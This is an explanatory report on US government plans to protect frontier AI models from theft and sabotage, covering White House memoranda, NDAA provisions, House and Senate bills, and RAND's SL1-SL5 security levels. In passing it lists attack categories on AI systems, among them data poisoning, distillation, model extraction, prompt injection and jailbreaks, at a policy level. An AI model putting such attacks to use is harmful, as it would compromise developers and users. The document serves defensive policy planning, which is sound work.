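# Government security planning for advanced AI: vulnerable assets and response thresholds

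## What is a government plan for securing advanced AI?

A government plan for securing advanced AI sets out how a state intends to protect the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, and the systems built on them, from theft and sabotage. These models and systems are also called frontier AI. Planners expect the attackers, whom officials call threat actors, to be foreign intelligence services and other groups with comparable money and skill. The state does not own most of these models or run the buildings that house them, because private companies develop them. The United States has gone furthest in putting its plans into public laws and orders.

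### The parts of an AI system

An advanced AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the program on thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch the program adjusts the values slightly to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. The final values are the model's weights, which RAND, a US research organisation, described in 2024 as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, but copying its weights is quick and inexpensive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because anyone who has a copy and knows the model's design can run it without repeating the training.

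Producing and using the weights also takes code, data and chips. Some of the developer's code runs the finished model, and some is used for training and so records the methods that worked. The training data include material anyone could collect from the internet and material the developer paid people to write or grade. The chips sit in servers that need fast networks, cooling and a lot of electricity.

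Two White House memoranda offer definitions of what a security plan could cover, one narrow and one broad. The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually known as National Security Memorandum 25, used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would substantially lower an outsider's costs of recreating, obtaining or using a model's abilities. This included model weights and, "in some cases", training data and code. The memorandum added that future kinds of AI might have different artifacts. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses the broader term "AI technology stack", which includes chips, servers, cloud services, data pipelines, models, the security measures around them and the applications on top. The narrow term suits planning against theft because it covers what a thief would want. The broad term is more useful for planning against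 sabotage, since an attacker can stop a model by breaking almost anything it depends on.

Several companies usually share the work of building and running an advanced AI model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic designs the model, trains it and sells access to it. A cloud provider owns or leases the chips and rents out time on them, and a data-centre operator manages the building, its power supply and its guards. One company can fill all of these roles, as Google largely does, but many developers rent. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that a company that needs large-scale computing must often sign a long-term contract with a "hyperscaler", one of the few firms with the very largest cloud networks. The weights of a leading model may therefore sit on a second company's machines, in a building where a third company's technicians have physical access. A government that wants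 better protection for those weights has to deal with all of these companies.

### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Theft means an attacker obtains the weights, code, data or know-how. The victim still has the original and may not notice for a long time. Sabotage means an attacker damages a system or stops it from working, for example by cutting the power to a data centre or slipping corrupted examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves (data poisoning). Misuse means somebody uses a working model, often through an ordinary customer account, for a harmful task such as breaking into a bank's network.

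Older terms from security engineering help distinguish theft, sabotage and misuse. Security engineers try to preserve a system's confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it runs when its owners need it). Theft breaches confidentiality, and sabotage breaches integrity or availability. Misuse may breach none of them, because the model is working as its developer built it but for the wrong person.

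Memorandum 25 defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from "cyber and physical attacks, thefts, and damage". It placed malicious use under "AI safety", along with accidents and unintended behaviour. Plans for securing advanced AI deal mainly with theft and sabotage. Governments handle misuse mostly through other programmes, in which they test what a model can do and ask the developer for safeguards.

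Protecting a model from theft overlaps with preventing its misuse, though. In distillation, one model is trained on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The attacker never touches the weights and only needs to send the model many questions, as any customer might. The White House nonetheless listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the dangers that agencies should help companies resist. Theft can also lead to misuse. A developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it has no such control over someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines. How well a model needs to be guarded therefore depends partly on how much harm it could do, so officials who write security plans need to consider the results of misuse tests.

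### Five questions

A government plan for securing advanced AI has to establish where data centres and developers are weak, which components a rival would gain most from stealing, how to detect an attack, who responds to it, and at what point the state takes a larger part. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), a 2025 U.S. House bill, would have required the National Security Agency to address much the same questions in an "AI Security Playbook".

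The answers depend on one another. Planners cannot rank the weak points until they have decided what is worth stealing, because a weak point matters little if it exposes nothing valuable. Stealing a file is harder to detect than a burglary because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Detection also has to be fast, at least for theft, because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas an operator can repair a sabotaged data centre.

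An AI company can isolate its networks, screen its staff and hire investigators, but it cannot spy on the foreign intelligence service that is targeting it. It also has little commercial reason to pay for defences against the best state hackers if its competitors do without them. These are arguments for government help, but they don't settle how much help to give, who should pay for it or what conditions it should carry.

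### The American bodies and their new names

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and develops good practice with industry, universities and other agencies. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center and is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, its mission concerns "U.S. National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base", meaning military and intelligence networks and the companies that supply the armed forces. A commercial AI developer only partly fits that description, although the page also lists the broader aim of defending the nation's AI. The agency's definition of AI security closely follows the wording of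 Memorandum 25, except that it replaces "cyber and physical attacks" with "digital attacks". Physical security may therefore be someone else's responsibility.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises civilian agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power and water whose loss would seriously damage the country. It also publishes the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a break-in on their networks. An executive order of June 2026 added to its work. The standards institute ANSI summarised the order's tasks for CISA, the Treasury and other agencies in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). They range from new security guidance to a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse concerns defending ordinary software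 more than protecting AI models.

The third body is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards laboratory. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

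On 29 September 2026 the administration adopted "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI, which led to the latest round of new names. In the title of an agency or a document, SI means what AI meant before. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

Judging by the tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre mostly tests for misuse. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and acts as industry's main contact in the government. It also helps write security guidelines for AI systems, which is its part in plans against theft. It is doubtful that the centre has the means for all this. An Associated Press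 report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and said it had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, members of Congress had begun to ask why it no longer published its assessments of particular AI systems. It still publishes some work on methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI.

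### Where the plans came from, and what still stands

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. The centre would bring together the agency's existing work on AI and security, according to the Defense Department account published by Joint Base San Antonio. In that day's Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), he warned that the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted". The announcement came after an NSA study identified the protection of AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to news coverage quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The agency had therefore recognised the risk of model theft before any president ordered a plan.

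The White House issued the orders on 24 October 2024 in Memorandum 25. It wrote that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose the fruits of AI innovation", and listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as their usual methods. Intelligence officials had 90 days to review whether the country's spying priorities gave enough weight to threats against American AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The memorandum does not define a critical node, but the term most naturally means a point on which much else depends, such as the only maker of some component. Agencies then had to reduce the risks on a continuing basis. The committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies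 also had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or critical technical artifacts.

The order required the intelligence services to answer the first question of a security plan by listing the weak points. Their deadline was 22 April 2025, three months after President Biden left office, and the order did not require anyone to publish the list.

President Trump's administration issued its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan concerns faster development and wider use of AI, but several passages address security. It says that data centres running AI for the military and the intelligence services must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and it recommends new technical standards for them. The Defense Department, the intelligence services, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the drafting, together with industry.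 This passage covers only government use, so it excludes a commercial data centre where a company trains its next model, even though that model's weights may be what a foreign intelligence service most wants. For commercial developers, the plan makes a single, more general recommendation, that agencies work with them against hackers, insiders and other threats.

The plan is more concrete about what happens after an attack or a failure. CISA would rewrite its incident playbooks to cover AI systems, and an agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer and, where appropriate, the centre at NIST. NIST would work with companies to prepare response teams for AI incidents, including the "fly-away kits" of equipment they carry to a site. Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center so that operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings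 about threats to AI. The plan lists all of these as "recommended policy actions", and its passages on data centres and incident response set no dates.

Memorandum 25 is the only one of these foundations no longer in force. On 5 June 2026, a new presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded and replaced it and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said its "ideological mandates" held back the use of AI, a criticism that has little to do with the old memorandum's orders on foreign theft. Concern about theft remained. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described an attempt to speed up adoption while hardening the systems against foreign adversaries. But the new memorandum's public text contains no order to list critical nodes and does not use the term "critical technical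 artifacts". The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which could contain an equivalent.

The NSA centre is still operating, under its new name. The Action Plan was also still guiding agencies in mid-2026. When NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium at the end of May, one reason it gave was to carry out the plan better (The National, 2026).

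## What does United States law require the plan to contain?

Federal law requires the NSA to write security guidance for AI, but not the full AI Security Playbook that members of the House first proposed. Congress enacted the requirement on 18 December 2025 as section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defence policy law. Section 6601 is in the part of that law that contains the intelligence agencies' authorization act. Unlike Memorandum 25, which a later president withdrew, the requirement stays in force until Congress changes it. Section 6601 is about a page long, and comparing it with the two longer bills that preceded it, one in each chamber, shows how much Congress left to the NSA's judgment.

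### The House bill, H.R. 3919

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919 on 11 June 2025 with another Republican and two Democrats. It would have directed the NSA director to develop strategies against the theft of "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI systems with abilities so critical that, in the director's judgment, their theft would pose a grave threat to national security. The bill gives examples: systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, in cyberattack, in persuasion or in research, and systems that can act autonomously or improve themselves. The definition covers systems built by companies or the government. The bill sets no test score or computing threshold, so the director would have decided which models to cover. Executive Order 14409 has since introduced a classified threshold,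 though only for cyber capabilities.

The definition of theft covers any unauthorised acquisition or copying of models, weights, architectures (a model's design) and "core algorithmic insights". The methods it lists include cyberattacks, insiders and side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use. It also lists "exploitation of public interfaces", which would arguably cover distillation. The requirements do not cover sabotage, so the NSA could have satisfied every clause without considering an attacker who wanted to wreck a data centre.

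The playbook was to have five elements, beginning with weak points in "advanced AI data centers and among advanced AI developers". The NSA would have had to concentrate on dangers that are absent or milder in conventional information technology. This would have kept the playbook from repeating general cybersecurity advice, but it might also have drawn attention away from stolen passwords and unpatched software, which attackers can exploit at an AI company as well as at a bank.

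The bill also required the plan to cover any component or information that would "meaningfully contribute" to a threat actor's progress towards covered AI technologies if the actor gained access to it. The bill names models and their key parts, as well as core insights about training, engineering and inference (running the finished model), so know-how counts whether it is in a file or in a researcher's head.

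The clause on response called for strategies to detect, prevent and respond to "cyber threats". This is narrower than the bill's definition of technology theft, which covers an engineer who walks out with a drive in his pocket. It is unclear whether the clause would have required the NSA to plan for that kind of theft.

The remaining two elements concerned the role of the state. The NSA would have had to identify "the levels of security, if any," that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. Such a level is a protection threshold, a strength of security that a company could not reach by itself. The words "if any" left the agency free to conclude that there was no such level. For any level it did identify, it would have had to analyse how the government would help to reach it, and to describe "a hypothetical initiative" to build covered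 AI in a highly secure government environment. The description had to consider at least the following:

- cybersecurity protocols and the protection of model weights
- insider threats, including staff vetting and security clearances
- control over who has access
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
- plans for contingencies and emergencies

The bill did not ask the NSA to recommend such a project, and it authorised no money for one.

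The bill also would not have given the government new power over companies. Subsection (f) provides that nothing in the clause on security levels authorises or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action". This disclaimer does not cover the clause on the government project, but that matters little because every duty in the bill falls on the NSA's director. A finding that some models needed government protection would have gone to Congress in a report, and any new power to act on it would have required another law.

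The NSA would have had to review industry documents, interview experts, hold round tables and visit sites where companies develop AI. Companies could have declined, since the bill gives the NSA no right to enter their buildings or demand their files. The bill also exempts these contacts from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires such committees to meet in public and open their records. The NSA would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect AI models from nation states. The bill names no organisation, but the description fits RAND, which runs several such centres and published the 2024 work on model weights.

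The bill allowed detailed methods and intelligence assessments to go into a classified annex. An unclassified part would contain general guidelines and best practices for "relevant individuals", including people at companies, and the final report also needed a public version. The drafters evidently distinguished "unclassified" from "public", as officials usually do, because an agency can restrict the circulation of an unclassified document. A first report was due to the two intelligence committees 90 days after enactment, with a summary of progress and an outline of the remaining sections. The final report was due after 270 days.

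### The Senate bill, S. 3202

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, on 19 November 2025. Kelly's office called the House bill a companion to S. 3202 in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. The two bills differ a good deal, although companion bills often have the same wording.

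The Senate bill directs the NSA to "develop and disseminate security guidance" instead of a "playbook", and the guidance would cover sabotage as well as theft. It would address weaknesses in covered AI and the "artificial intelligence supply chain" rather than in data centres and developers. The bill defines this supply chain as models, the computers that train and run them, training and test data, software frameworks and any other component that an AI system needs. The definition would include a company that sells training data even if it had never built a model.

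S. 3202 contains neither the levels of government involvement nor the hypothetical project. Its general guidance does include most of the safeguards that the House bill attached to the project: protection of weights, staff vetting, network access control and counterintelligence. Measures that a government laboratory might have used to guard its models thus become advice for the companies that already have them. Kelly's announcement also promised "contingency plans", which matches the House bill's list for the government project, but nothing in the text of S. 3202 corresponds to it.

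Two provisions are new. The guidance must include classified material for briefing "service providers", a term the bill does not define but which probably means cloud companies and other suppliers. The NSA must also consult other agencies as appropriate, including the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the AI centre at NIST. But its review of industry documents covers only publicly available ones, and the bill contains no exemption from the advisory-committee law. The reports are due later, at 180 and 365 days, though the final one must still have a public version.

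AGORA, a database of AI laws run by researchers at Georgetown University, still listed S. 3202 (2025) as a proposal in February 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What Congress enacted in section 6601

Section 6601 adds the guidance to the functions of the NSA's AI Security Center, which got its own basis in statute a year earlier, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted. The new function is to develop guidance "to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The director must do three things in developing it:

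- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on problems unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage
- identify the elements of the supply chain, the development process or the product's life that would help an adversary make progress or would let it compromise AI systems
- identify strategies "to identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" in the face of cyber threats from hostile states

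The five verbs in the last item, which S. 3202 also uses, match the original five functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many American organisations use to structure their defences. The House bill's "detect, prevent, and respond" leaves out recovery, which matters mainly after sabotage.

The NSA's guidance must cover sabotage as well as theft. The sentence of the statute that creates the new function mentions only theft, and someone could cite it to argue for narrower guidance, but the first two elements include sabotage, and the elements are mandatory.

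| | H.R. 3919 (House bill, June 2025) | S. 3202 (Senate bill, November 2025) | Section 6601 (law, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft, with sabotage in the required elements |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced actors | States and other well-resourced actors | Hostile states |
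| AI covered | Systems whose theft the director judges a grave threat | Systems whose theft the director judges a grave threat | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
| Where to look for weak points | Data centres and developers | AI technologies and their supply chain | AI technologies |
| What a rival would gain from | Models, their key parts and core insights | Elements of the supply chain | Elements of the supply chain, development or product life |
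| Response | Detect, prevent, respond | Identify, protect, detect, respond, recover | Identify, protect, detect, respond, recover |
| Levels needing government involvement | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Hypothetical government project | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Consulting developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 and 365 days | None |

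The enacted text also leaves more undefined than the bills did. The bills would have required the director to decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to be covered. Section 6601 covers "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" without defining the phrase, so the NSA could write guidance for a handful of frontier models or for the whole industry. The section also does not define "technology theft" or mention model weights, insiders or public interfaces, so the NSA decides whether the guidance has to address distillation. The section covers a smaller group of attackers than the bills did, because it is limited to nation-state adversaries. Both bills would also have treated a criminal gang with a large budget as a threat actor.

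The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and companies, and may supply computing resources for that work. The section creates no duties for AI developers. AGORA's entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) classifies the provision as applying mainly to the government.

The lack of deadlines may matter more than any of these changes. Section 6601 sets no deadline for the NSA and requires no report to Congress on its progress, though the intelligence committees can still ask in a hearing or a private briefing. If the House bill's timetable had applied from the day the act became law, a final report would have been due to the committees by 14 September 2026. The Senate bill's timetable would have given the NSA until 18 December 2026.

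The act does not explain why it leaves out the involvement levels, the hypothetical project or the deadlines. The first two were already missing from the Senate bill, and Kelly's announcement of that bill does not discuss them. The Congressional Research Service's neutral summary for members of Congress, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), describes section 6601 in one sentence and does not compare it with the earlier bills. If the negotiators recorded a reason, it is most likely in the explanatory statement that the chairmen of the intelligence committees had printed in the Congressional Record. Section 6003 of the act treats that statement as an official guide to carrying out the intelligence provisions. Section 6601 does not stop the NSA from studying government involvement on its own initiative.

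### Has the NSA issued the guidance?

There is no public sign that the guidance required by Section 6601 has been issued. The section provides that the director "shall publish" it, but lets the director choose who receives it and whether to share it "at unclassified or classified levels". A classified document sent to a few cleared employees at a few companies could meet the requirement.

In July 2026 the newest item under artificial intelligence on the NSA's news page was dated 3 December 2025, fifteen days before section 6601 became law. It announced advice, written with CISA and Australian and other agencies, on bringing AI into operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. An item from May 2025 announced guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. The NSA did not present anything on the page as the guidance that section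 6601 requires. A developer without cleared staff therefore had no document to follow, though the agency may have written a classified version, which the law allows.

### The Defense Department and its contractors

The same act gives the Defense Department firmer instructions about the AI that it uses. Section 1512 required the Secretary of Defense to put a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity in place within 180 days, which meant by 16 June 2026. The policy has to cover threats specific to AI, and the section lists them:

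- malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model (a model serialization attack)
- tampering with the model itself
- leaks of data
- hostile instructions planted in material that the model reads (prompt injection)
- reconstruction of a model from its answers (model extraction)
- prompts that get round a model's safeguards (jailbreaks)
- attacks through suppliers

Model extraction is close to distillation, so this section names a method of theft that section 6601 does not. The secretary also had to review how well the department's existing practices worked and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover gaps in protection, unauthorised AI software (including foreign models) in use at the department, and any further powers the department needed. The section does not require the department to publish the report.

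Section 1513 requires the secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to write it into the department's procurement rules or take similar action. Private companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under a defence agreement would have to comply, so the rules could cover a cloud provider as well as the developer. The covered material includes source code, weights, training data and the details of training methods, which is a fuller list of potential targets for theft than the one in section 6601.

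The framework must address insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must be proportional to the harm that stealing or altering the system would cause. Under the heading "extreme security risks", the section gives priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the strongest attackers. The strictest requirements on contractors must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's name for networks that carry classified information or support intelligence work and weapons. On paper, American law therefore sets a very high standard of protection for some privately developed AI.

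The secretary must weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development, and must tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. The framework must build as far as possible on existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors show that they meet set standards. The section required an update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself.

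Its reach also depends on what the department buys. It does not cover developers without a defence contract, and it apparently does not cover an unreleased model that the department has not acquired, even if that model is attractive to a foreign intelligence service. The section does not specify whether paying for access to a model on the company's own servers counts as "acquiring" it. If it does, the rules could protect the weights of a developer's main commercial product; otherwise, they may protect only copies made for the government.

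The neighbouring sections are mostly about protecting the government from unreliable or hostile AI. Section 1532 bars the department from using systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with some exceptions, and section 6604 orders the removal of DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' systems. Section 1533 creates a team to assess the models the department develops or buys. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) traced this provision to a priority of the AI Action Plan. Section 6602 makes theft slightly harder to prevent. It tells intelligence agencies to promote the sharing of code, models and weights with one another, where this is practical and does not endanger their sources, which saves money but creates more copies of the weights to guard.

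### The proposals for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its next authorization bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) does not restore the House bill's security levels or its hypothetical project, and its main contribution to AI security is a channel for warnings.

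Section 701 would have the NSA's AI Security Center start a three-year pilot programme within 180 days. The centre would share intelligence with organisations that develop or run AI and that serve the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The definition of a participant requires "a United States citizen", but other clauses mention a participant's employees, so the drafters presumably meant companies. The intelligence could concern break-ins, sabotage and attempts to extract a model's abilities to build a foreign one, which describes distillation without using the word. Before sharing a document, the centre could lower its classification or remove details that would expose a source. Companies could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity. Information they gave the government in return would be exempt from public-records requests.

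Under the committee's limits on the pilot, the sharing mechanism "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development. The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views. The pilot would therefore give companies intelligence that they cannot gather themselves but let them decide how much protection to adopt, and it would not help developers without government customers.

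Section 704 would give the AI Security Center a subsidised test-bed where academic and private researchers could study AI security. They could examine a proprietary model before its release if the vendor consented, and the NSA would then share guidance to help vendors protect their models voluntarily. The section relies on resources from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It would also insert the test-bed where section 6601 put the security guidance in the statute, without adjusting the cross-references, so the rules on the guidance would refer to the test-bed instead. The drafters seem to have worked from the law as it stood before December 2025.

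Other sections of S. 4615 cover the subject in less depth. Section 703 would require the intelligence agencies to track compromises of their own AI systems. Section 709 would provide for proliferation assessments on exports of AI technology, a term that includes any model weights of American origin. Section 710 deals with AI weaknesses under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use.

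The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in a closed-door session in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) reports that this version would "codify and expand" the AI Security Center and strengthen the sharing of information on AI threats across the government. The centre already has a basis in statute, so expanding it would matter more than codifying it.

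None of this was law in early December 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 234 of the bill provides for a pilot programme on automated data-security tools for the Defense Department's AI systems. Division F is an intelligence authorization act for 2027, and intelligence provisions would now reach the president this year through it. The sections of S. 4615 are the Senate committee's proposals from May, which the negotiators could alter or drop.

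## Where are AI data centres and developers vulnerable?

AI developers and data centres are vulnerable wherever a person, a network connection or a supplier can reach something worth stealing or breaking. The best-documented breaches involve employees, contractors and office systems, while there is much less public evidence of tampered hardware. Section 6601 requires the NSA to identify such weak points but lets the agency decide how.

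### How planners find weak points

A planner begins by listing assets, such as the weights, the training code, the researchers' methods and the chips that keep the service running. The list has to include every copy, since a thief needs only one. For each asset, the planner traces the routes by which an attacker could reach it: employees, technicians, other customers' programs on the same machines, and suppliers who send updates or spare parts. The planner then judges how capable an attacker would have to be to use each route, and ranks the routes by the consequences of a successful attack.

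Take an imaginary developer with 300 employees. It trains a model on chips that it rents from a cloud company, in a building that a third company runs. The finished weights sit there in an encrypted store. Some months ago, engineers copied them to a test system to diagnose a fault, and nobody deleted the copy. Researchers discuss their methods on an internal chat system, and customers use the model over the internet. The planner's list might look like this:

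| Route | What the attacker reaches | Weakest attacker likely to succeed | Consequence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten copy on the test system | Weights | Professional criminal | Permanent loss of control over the model | 1 |
| Employee with access to the main store | Weights | Insider | Permanent loss of control over the model | 2 |
| Internal chat system | Research methods | Professional criminal | Loss of know-how, some of which soon dates | 3 |
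| Technician in the rented building | Chips that hold the weights in use | Foreign intelligence service | Loss of the weights or damage to a training run | 4 |
| Power supply | The working service | Group able to attack the site | Outage of days or weeks | 5 |

The test system comes first because a fairly ordinary attacker could use it to reach the most valuable asset. A government planner might rank the power supply higher if a military command depended on the service, or the rented building higher if intelligence reports showed that a foreign agency was recruiting data-centre technicians.

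The riskiest route deserves attention first, because securing the others may barely reduce the total risk. Suppose the planner guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance of theft in a year through the test system and a 2 per cent chance through each of the other two routes to the weights. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one successful theft is 1 − (0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 23 per cent. Halving both of the smaller risks lowers the total only to 22 per cent. Deleting the forgotten copy on the test system lowers it to 4 per cent.

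In practice, planners rarely have such numbers, and the routes are seldom independent, because one stolen password may open several of them. The arithmetic still shows why RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

To match attack routes to attackers, planners need a common scale of attacker strength. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides one, and later standards and company policies have borrowed from it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", each with all the abilities of the weaker ones. For each category, they described a security level (SL), the protection a developer would need against attacks of that strength.

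| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
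| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, safeguards equal to those for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Higher levels add more layers of defence because the strongest attackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so a defender has to assume that several barriers have already failed.

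The categories describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount an SL4-type operation more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. The security level a developer needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model, which may change when the developer releases a better one. RAND is also less confident about defences against stronger attackers. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

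To decide what each level must withstand, the researchers compiled 38 types of attack in nine classes:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy or a wrong setting
- exploiting features specific to AI, which includes distillation
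- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment
- entering a building or tampering with machines
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, bribing or coercing people

The list of 38 attack types includes a type only if there was evidence of real use, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each type was for each category of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Eight of the types were probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore have no defence against those eight, even if it passes all its own tests.

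The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking, which accounts for the first four classes. They disagreed widely about eavesdropping, physical intrusion, suppliers and human spies. Evidence about these methods is scarce outside intelligence agencies, which is a good reason for a government to take part in the planning. Several national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the scores may be too low for the strongest attackers.

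The specialists also disagreed about the defences at the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some believed a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to a few dozen or fewer, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed much less about SL1 and SL2.

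The scale's main limitation for government planners is that it measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND left out sabotage and the secrecy of code and training data. A data centre could in principle meet SL4 and still lose power after an attack on its electricity supply. RAND also intended the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a standard that an auditor could certify.

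RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) fills one of these gaps by extending the scale to research know-how, including training methods and design ideas. It identifies 44 types of attack, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The experts rated human spying and careless staff as serious risks at every level of attacker, including the weakest. Limits on data leaving the building would not stop a researcher from giving away a method in a conference talk or a chat at a party.

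Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, with each employee learning only the part of a project they need. At the upper levels they add shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would disrupt daily work more than locking down the weights does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2. A thief who could not get the model might then still learn how to build one.

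### Is SL5 achievable?

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop, and a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to put all of them in place. Models that interact with the internet were a particular problem, because nobody could then protect them against the most capable attackers.

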